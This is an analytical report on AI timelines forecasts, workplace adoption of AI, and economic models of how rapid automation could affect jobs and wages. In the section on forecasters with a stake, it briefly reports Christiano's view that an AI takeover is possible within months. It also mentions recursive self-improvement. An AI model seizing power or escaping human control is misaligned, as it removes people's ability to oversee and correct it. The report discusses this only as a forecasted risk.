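| Davidson, 2023 | 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | About 3 years |
| Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's 2025 model | Automated coding | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Kokotajlo's settings, AI Futures Project | Automated coding | Superintelligence | 1 year, or 1.75 with one of Lifland's values |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automated AI research | General expertise | Probably months |
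| METR's pilot study, 2025 | Threefold acceleration | General expertise | No estimate; many experts equated the two |
| Field and colleagues, interviews in 2025 | Automated AI research | General expertise | No common estimate |

The short intervals in the AI Futures model come largely from an assumption. The model simulates progress in AI research in detail, then converts that progress into general ability, a step the AI Futures Project describes as very rough. It does not separately model how AI would learn to run a hospital ward or advise a client. If Reed is right about the lack of data on such work, the interval could be years longer than the model estimates, even if its dates for AI research are correct.

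### Forecasts from people with a stake

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic more specifically forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to state this forecast precisely enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. These executives know about unreleased models, but they also need to persuade investors to fund the next ones.

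Paul Christiano's recent warnings concern catastrophe rather than the automation of work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause. An AI system could cause a catastrophe long before it could replace an accountant at a reasonable cost, so these dates provide little direct evidence about employment.

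Christiano, who gave the warnings in a personal capacity, sits on OpenAI's board and is married to Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra has said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause and names METR's report as the biggest single reason for its November update. None of this makes the forecasts wrong, and a seat on OpenAI's board would, if anything, be a reason to sound less alarmed. But several alarming forecasts in the same month shouldn't count as independent pieces of evidence when they rest on one report, much of which Anthropic redacted.

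People who follow the field closely differ on timing. Mowshowitz puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, a few years later than the AI Futures Project does.

### Predictions of the 2026 speed-up

The doubled pace at Anthropic surprised almost everyone who had published an estimate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, the most aggressive of the group's three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more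 in November. Only Anthropic came close, with an estimate of 1.5 or higher in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

METR's range is wide enough to be consistent with some of these forecasts. If the overall speed-up is 1.3, the lower end of the range, and AI causes 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, then AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range.

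*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario that makes checkable predictions. It describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its writers thought that year the most likely, but their median estimates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was averaging about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to the predictions.

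Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's effect on research had grown by then, but the source of the estimate had also changed, from the forecasters' reading of public evidence to METR's judgement from inside a company. Naam finds the scenario far too optimistic on another measure, the length of real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI. Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind *AI 2027* therefore depends on which prediction is checked.

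### What forecasters' records can show

On questions with clear answers, experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025.

In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that 33% meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so the miss is less dramatic than it looks.

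Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance to AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. This is consistent with the forecast but makes it look slow. If the chance were the same each year until AI succeeded, a 60% chance over 15 years would mean about a 6% chance per year.

These misses are a good reason to expect benchmark results earlier than a panel's median, but a weaker reason to move its 2050 forecast by the same proportion, because they all concern tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts that resolve quickly are bound to be mostly about such tasks. Nobody has yet been able to check a panel's forecasts about AI matching or replacing lawyers or managers. The panel expects little further change in entry-level hiring at the biggest technology companies.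 The median expert thinks recruits with up to a year's experience will still make up about 7% of new hires there in 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023.

Older forecasts went wrong in both directions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ray Kurzweil said it would arrive in the late 2020s, a forecast that now looks far better than it did for most of the time since. Cotra's 2020 estimate was 2050. Davidson's 2023 model originally gave 2040, but updating it for the faster growth in compute and algorithms that followed gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasting AGI by using the brain to estimate how much compute it would need has a surprisingly good record, though the predictions for the late 2020s can't be fully judged yet.

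Individual forecasters' track records are harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo as a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. His success deserves some weight, but people remember the essay because it did well, and many other forecasts from 2021 have been forgotten.

The AI Futures Project's medians have also moved a long way in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for AI that could fully automate coding was 2030. By December 2025 it was mid-2032, mainly because the group had rebuilt its model and secondarily because of new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it back to mid-2030, and by November Lifland expected the harder milestone of automated research in 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a median that moves by more than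 two years and then at least as far back, all within two years, should be read with a margin of error at least that wide.

The group's prediction of automated AI research in 2027 will be one of the first of these major forecasts to come due. If companies keep developing AI at full speed and 2027 ends without automated AI research, the model will have failed an important test. If governments or companies slow development before then, as the forecasters hope, the prediction will remain untested because it assumes no slowdown.

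## Adoption and jobs so far

About three-quarters of American businesses still report not using AI, although GPT-5.2 has matched industry experts on GDPval's job tasks. Adoption figures in other surveys range from a sixth of employees to nearly nine in ten organisations, mostly because the surveys count different things.

### Businesses, employees and profits

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of American employers whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% said they had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) puts the latest figure at a quarter, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. Figures from before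 November 2025 aren't comparable because the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services" until then (Federal Reserve, 2026).

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025. This count gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, which is the share of workers whose firm uses AI somewhere, not the share who use it themselves. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a separate survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may have used it without their employer's knowledge.

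Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their job. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. A year earlier, the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

Even frequent users have changed only parts of their work. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that they spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. The Saudi newspaper Okaz gives more of the numbers. About half of frequent users spend less time gathering information, but 21% spend more time checking and correcting what AI produces, and 83% spend as long in meetings as before. In an earlier round of the survey, only about one in ten employees at organisations adopting AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets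 done there, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*

McKinsey's survey found the highest adoption rate, but its respondents rated the results lowest. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, and 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025, and 6% both attributed at least 5% of that profit to AI and called its effect significant.

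These are managers' impressions, since few companies can isolate AI's contribution in their accounts. Of the respondents who described their own experience of AI, about 44% were top executives and only 13% had no managerial role. The profit figure is a share of organisations, so it would stay at 37% even if the companies that already profit from AI doubled their gains.

| Measure | What it counts | Latest figure |
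|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | About 25%, reported in December 2026 |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose employer used AI in any function | 32%, around the end of 2025 |
| Gallup, any use | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Gallup, daily use | Employees who use AI at work every day | 16%, third quarter of 2026 |
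| McKinsey, adoption | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in some function | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 |
| McKinsey, profit | Respondents who credit AI with any operating profit | 37%, May–June 2026 |

None of these surveys measures how much of the work AI does. A firm that uses AI to write one newsletter counts the same as one that has handed all its accounting over to AI, so even the Census figure is an upper limit on the share of firms that AI has changed much.

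### Why faster tasks don't bring as much more output

Software is the best place to see what happens to the time AI saves, because developers adopted AI early and their tools log each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who started using AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

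| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Seventeen times as much code led to 30% more releases. Some of the extra code is probably padding, since AI tends to write verbose code, but that can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues think that the stages people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release, are slowing the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, so more of one does little to replace the other.

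With Demirer and colleagues' values, the standard formula implies that an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did all the later stages at their old pace. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised releases by about 10%. Agents raised them further because they also take on some of the later work. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the gap may narrow as tools automate more of the stages.

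The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps didn't increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. App store figures exclude software that companies write for themselves, though, which may account for much of the benefit. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build its own with AI.

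The gains can be larger inside a company that pushes hard for them. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year, and gave them AI tools without a spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

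How much of this was due to AI is less certain. His team's main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods gave about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero by the usual standard, though these methods probably understate a benefit that grows with practice. Developers gained about 12% when they first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. The extra pull requests were also larger than the old ones, so people hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

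Code review changed just as much. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and the company coped mainly by automating reviews. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This suggests that obvious errors did not become more common, but design problems can take years to cause serious trouble.

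He and colleagues call the firm an unusually favourable site. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. Most large organisations have a lot of old software and old procedures.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI had sped up coding, analysis and writing, which left more ideas waiting for experiments and more output to verify.

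The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, led the study, but OpenAI's figures are consistent with its findings. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, and that scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of requests. If a laboratory can run only ten experiments a month, having a hundred good ideas instead of twenty helps only by letting it choose a better ten.

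### Young workers and missing jobs

The bottlenecks help explain why AI could make individual tasks much faster without causing an obvious fall in employment. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, whereas 32% had expected a reduction in the previous survey. Even so, the share expecting one in the coming year has risen to 39%.

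Payroll records can show changes that managers don't notice or don't report. In the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and were smaller or absent where people mostly use it to help them do tasks themselves.

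This pattern would make sense if AI replaced beginners' textbook knowledge before the judgement that comes with experience. The output studies are inconclusive on whether it does. At the software company, the gain from AI did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers. But this is weak evidence about hiring, because a firm can make its juniors more productive and still decide it needs fewer of them.

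Other studies have found very little effect on jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. They ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that America's mix of occupations was not changing unusually fast compared with earlier periods of new technology.

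These findings don't necessarily conflict with the payroll study. If the most exposed occupations employ a fifth of all workers, and people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of that group, then a 13% fall in these young people's employment would reduce employment in the exposed occupations by about 1% and total employment by about 0.2%. That would be hard to see in national statistics, even though someone leaving university would easily notice it. The Danish study also looked at chatbots, in a country with different employment laws, and all three studies appeared before the agents of 2026.

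The newest estimate is much larger but less specific. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US calculated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the report points to AI as a possible cause.

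The timing makes it hard to attribute all of the decline to AI. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old. Demirer and colleagues date the first widely used coding agent to February 2025. At the start of that year, only around 9% of firms said they planned to use AI within six months, based on the older and narrower Census question. So for nearly two years of the decline, AI was probably too weak and too little used to explain much of it.

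Several other things happened at about the same time:

- **Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023. Expensive borrowing hits firms that are spending now for growth later, which includes much of the technology industry.
- **Earlier over-hiring.** Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic. If white-collar employment was unusually high in early 2023, part of the later fall was a return to normal.
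- **Offshoring.** Remote work showed employers which jobs people could do from anywhere, including from countries with lower wages. Many of these jobs are also exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate these causes from AI. They compared workers within the same firm, so a shock that cut all of a firm's hiring equally would not produce their result. They also got similar results after leaving out technology firms and, in another test, jobs suited to remote work. A general slump or a simple wave of offshoring is therefore a less convincing explanation for the young workers' losses. But higher interest rates could still have hurt juniors in exposed jobs more than their colleagues, for instance by ending the new projects for which firms usually hire them. The Burning Glass figure is a comparison with a trend and does not control for these other causes.

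Expectations about AI could also reduce hiring before AI can do the work. A manager who thinks an assistant's job will disappear in two years has a reason not to fill it today. This drop in hiring would in a sense be an effect of AI, but it would be poor evidence of what AI can do. Firms might also reverse it if their expectations turned out to be wrong.

I would read the evidence differently if the losses had begun in 2025, grown fastest at firms that use AI heavily, and continued after borrowing became cheaper.

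### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most of AI's effect on work to come slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) divides the process into four stages. Companies improve the models, then build products around them. Early users learn how to work with the products. Finally, over decades, organisations restructure to take advantage of what has become possible. Narayanan thinks this last stage has hardly begun, even in software.

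The main precedent is electricity. Factories once ran on a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came when they realised that power could go wherever they needed it and laid out the factory around the flow of work. According to the transcript on AI as Normal Technology, this took 40 years and also required new ways to train, hire and manage workers.

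Narayanan therefore concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim is about when AI is deployed, so it could be true even if AI research became fully automated next year. But Narayanan says the wider framework holds only until some discontinuity, possibly caused by recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones.

The adoption data fit this account well. Employees save time on separate tasks, few see their workplace transformed, and profits lag behind use. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the organisations that gained most from AI had fundamentally redesigned some of their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But only 92 respondents belonged to the first group, and successful companies may find it easier to reorganise.

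### Agents that reorganise the work themselves

A sufficiently capable AI agent might be able to redesign the workplace that adopts it, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. The agent could map how a firm handles an insurance claim, write the software to connect the firm's old databases, move the records and train the staff. Much of what firms spend on adopting a technology goes to cognitive work, and AI that could do most cognitive work could presumably do much of this.

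Firms might also need to reorganise less to use better agents. Today's systems need people to prepare their instructions and check their results, so firms have to build new routines around them. An agent as dependable as a good remote employee could use the same email, documents and software as everyone else. Narayanan objects that such "drop-in" replacement failed with electricity. But steam-powered factories had no routines for using a motor in every machine, whereas firms already have routines for taking on a new colleague.

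Some evidence from the software studies supports this reply. Agents have begun to ease bottlenecks that autocomplete did not, and the company in He and colleagues' study moved much of its reviewing to AI within months. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could also ease bottlenecks in science, for example by searching health records for patients who qualify for a clinical trial, but AI could not make those patients respond to a drug any sooner.

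AI agents can speed up the parts of adoption that consist of analysis, programming and paperwork. They can't give themselves a medical licence, accept legal liability or make a board trust them, and people in a threatened department have little reason to help. New firms that start with AI can avoid some of these obstacles, but they still have to win customers from older competitors, and in medicine or law they face the same regulators. Adoption therefore seems likely to take less than forty years for office work already done on computers, but more than a few months in most professions.

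### Slow change before a sudden jump

All the data so far come from a period when AI could do parts of most jobs but very few whole ones. Employment may respond quite differently once AI can do whole jobs. For example, if a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and AI does nine of them instantly, one worker can produce ten times as much. If customers want ten times as much at the lower price, the firm still needs all its workers. Once AI can do the tenth task too, the firm needs none of them. A researcher studying employment before that point would have seen it stay flat and found no effect from AI.

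Customers rarely want ten times as much of anything, so in practice some jobs would probably disappear earlier. But the example shows why small effects today don't imply that a modest further improvement would also have small effects. The estimate of 0.25 for software has the same weakness, because it describes how AI's output combines with human effort while people do the later stages. It stops being relevant once AI does those stages.

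A sudden jump in AI's abilities would also undermine the methods these studies use. The payroll study compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, and the GitHub study compares developers who use AI with similar developers who don't. If AI became able to do nearly all cognitive work within a year or two, few office jobs would remain unexposed to serve as a comparison. The exposure measures that researchers built around chatbots would be out of date.

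Firms' plans give limited warning of a sudden change in AI adoption. According to TechInformed, over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by then. Those forecasts were accurate, but adoption was growing steadily at the time. In 2023, firms had expected adoption to grow about twice as fast as it did. We can't judge from either case how well firms would anticipate a break in the trend.

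Extrapolating from programmers to hospitals or courts could also lead us to expect change too soon. Programmers adopted AI quickly because they understand computers, can test the results and need nobody's permission to try a new tool. So far, even the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic has had no obvious effect on the results of adoption surveys. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reported that 52% of employees used AI at all in the second quarter of 2026. That share rose by only one percentage point in the third quarter, as did the share using it daily.

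The number of AI users will become less informative as more people use AI at least occasionally. Better early signs would be people having to correct AI's work less often and a smaller gap between the amount of code written and the amount of software released. Both would suggest that AI was taking over the stages of work where human effort is now scarce, and both could appear well before total employment changed.

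## Demand for human skill under rapid automation

Economists usually model a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over one task, employers need less labour for each unit they produce, but the product also gets cheaper and customers may buy more of it. Automation can therefore raise or lower demand for the people who do the remaining tasks. The effect depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls, and on whether any tasks are left for people to do.

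### Nine tasks out of ten

In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans replies that there might instead be less work and fewer people doing it.

In the earlier example, a job has ten equally long tasks, and AI makes nine of them nearly free. Each unit of output then takes a tenth as much labour. The price also falls to a tenth if labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, this price cut multiplies sales by 10^ε, so employment becomes 10^ε / 10 times its old level.

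| Price elasticity of demand | Sales | Employment | Employment if labour was only 60% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 15% |
| 1 | 10 times | 100% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316% | 32% |

The sales figures apply to the first employment column. In the last column, rent, materials and other costs stay the same, so the price falls only to 46% of its old level. Employment then drops by two-thirds even at an elasticity of 1.5, and keeping everyone employed would require an elasticity of nearly 3. Demand also tends to become less responsive to price once customers have most of what they want.

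Once AI can do the tenth task too, production needs no human labour. Employment then falls to zero whatever the elasticity, whether it was at 32% or 316% of its original level, unless people accept pay no higher than the cost of having AI do the task. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment would have grown at every earlier step, reaching 141% with five tasks left and 316% with one left, so a profession may be close to disappearing even while it is growing.

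Radiology is an example of the growing phase. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating even 75% of their tasks could raise their pay. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI could do their whole job. The United States had 350,000 telephone operators in 1950, before automation eliminated the job, according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro worker* (2026).

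### Which expertise remains

When an occupation loses some of its tasks, its pay and employment can move in opposite directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compared the tasks of 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018. It used the wording of each task's description to estimate how much expertise the task required, since descriptions of expert tasks tend to contain rare, specialized words. When an occupation lost its less expert tasks, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations, because fewer people were qualified for the remaining work. When it lost its expert tasks, employment rose and pay fell, because more people could do the job.

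Computers took over routine work in both of these occupations, with opposite results:

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Bookkeepers kept the problem-solving, while stock clerks kept mostly counting, weighing and stocking. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that bookkeeping jobs may also have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. Their model excludes this explanation by assuming a price elasticity above 1.

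Demand for a profession's skill can fall while the profession grows. If AI took over diagnosis and left bedside care to people, hospitals might employ more staff but pay them less, and diagnostic training would lose much of its value.

Automation can also make the remaining expertise more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which poor work on one task reduces the value of the rest. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can spend the time on strategy, which improves the whole service. In such jobs, indices that add up the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses. But Gans notes that the effect on pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible prospect, because employers then have an alternative to the worker.

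### Wages while some tasks still need people

Jones uses the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold back production. In an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

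Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, so doing much more of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise by 50%.

Pay in the long run depends on whether some tasks always need people. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold, and nearly all income would eventually go to labour because it would be the only input still scarce. If machines could eventually do everything, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. In simulations based on past automation across American business, growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years. If machines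 everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, the two cases would diverge before 2060.

Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic. Their model also treats workers as interchangeable. A lawyer would have to move into the last 5% of tasks to share in labour's gains. Their examples of lasting human work include caring for a patient with dementia through the night and rewiring a renovated building.

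If automation is fast, wages may fall even while many tasks still require people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. In its model, machines can do every task below a rising threshold, and only people can do the rest. At first, people are scarce because nothing else can do their tasks. As the threshold rises, they crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually there are more people than those tasks require, so some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work.

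With Korinek and Suh's starting values, there is enough capital to do the work of 4.6 people for every actual worker, so people make up about 18% of the combined workforce of people and machines. If fewer than 18% of tasks need people, they are no longer scarce, and the wage falls to a little over a third of its starting level. Investment can prevent this, because having more machines per worker keeps people scarce for longer. With nine machine-equivalents per worker, human tasks could shrink to 10% before wages collapsed.

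Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race between automation and investment. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task a person can.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
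| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The last scenario is the most relevant to a sudden automation of office work. Wages take nine years to recover, which is a large part of a career, and the people who benefit from the recovery may not be the ones who lost their jobs.

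Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, every kind of production becomes more efficient, and wages can grow again even after a collapse. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the machine level even under business as usual. In Korinek and Suh's example, where the fixed resource receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years. They did not combine the two extensions, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

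### Comparative advantage and the price of compute

Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, people could still find work through comparative advantage, the principle that even a less productive worker should do the work that reduces other output the least. Say an hour on a computing cluster produces either 100 contracts or 20 language lessons, while a person can produce one contract or teach one lesson an hour. Each lesson the cluster produces means five fewer contracts, while each lesson the person teaches means only one fewer. It therefore makes sense for the person to teach and the cluster to write contracts.

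The principle doesn't guarantee a good wage. If the cluster costs $40 an hour to rent, each of its lessons costs $2, so nobody who considers the teacher's lessons equivalent to the cluster's will pay the teacher more than $2 an hour. With that wage the teacher can buy five contracts, which is better than spending the hour writing one. But the wage may not cover the teacher's rent, since owners of AI systems can also bid for land.

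*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) generalises this result. It assumes that AI can do all useful work with a finite amount of compute, including physical work through machines, and that compute keeps growing without limit. It distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance.

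AI has to supply some of every bottleneck product, even if people specialise in certain ones, because the number of people is limited and a growing economy needs more of each. The price of AI's compute therefore sets the wage of anyone doing the same work. Supplementary work may remain entirely human, but it pays less than the compute needed to replace it would cost, because otherwise employers would automate it. Wages stop rising with output, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

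A shortage of compute could support wages for some time after the capability date. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the world's computers together would equal at most 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion people would require at least an 80,000-fold increase, which would take almost ten years at the recent pace of doubling every seven months. The comparison is crude because AI may need more or fewer operations than a brain for the same work.

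Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI, because any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. This assumes that workers need only their own skill. In Korinek and Suh's model, where wages collapse, workers also depend on capital, which earns about three times as much after full automation. Workers in a zone without AI would have to pay that higher price for their equipment. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if people need scarce resources that AI also uses, though AI might help to increase the supply of some. People do need land and energy, so total wages could fall. Even if total wages hold up, wages in a particular profession could still fall.

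Trade with people also has costs. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses the popular comparison between people facing advanced AI and ants facing people. An AI with better uses for its time might still gain by leaving some work to people. But if instructing the $2 teacher and checking the lessons cost more than $2 an hour, the job would disappear despite comparative advantage.

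### How speed changes the outcome

In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, some tasks always need people, but the share of such tasks shrinks at a constant rate. With the values used in the simulations, long-run wages grow by 2% a year if that share shrinks by 1% a year, and by 18% if it shrinks by 9%. Faster automation then reduces wage growth, to 6% a year if the share shrinks by 15%. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages fall to the machine level and stay there. The exact rates depend on a very high assumed return on capital. It is more credible that, in general, workers can gain from moderate automation and lose from rapid automation, even if machines never take over every task.

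Retraining becomes less useful as AI progress speeds up, because people still take as long to retrain. Suppose AI would master an occupation in 12 years at the old pace, and a worker needs three years to train for it. The worker can then use the new skill for nine years. If AI progresses twice as fast, it masters the occupation in six years, and the worker can use the skill for only three. If it progresses four times as fast, it masters the occupation in three years, just as the worker finishes training.

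A skill can also lose its value in the middle of a career. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a worker's training loses its value once machines match that worker's skill level. The best-trained workers have the most to lose. Workers whose skills machines can't yet match can earn more and more, but their number keeps shrinking.

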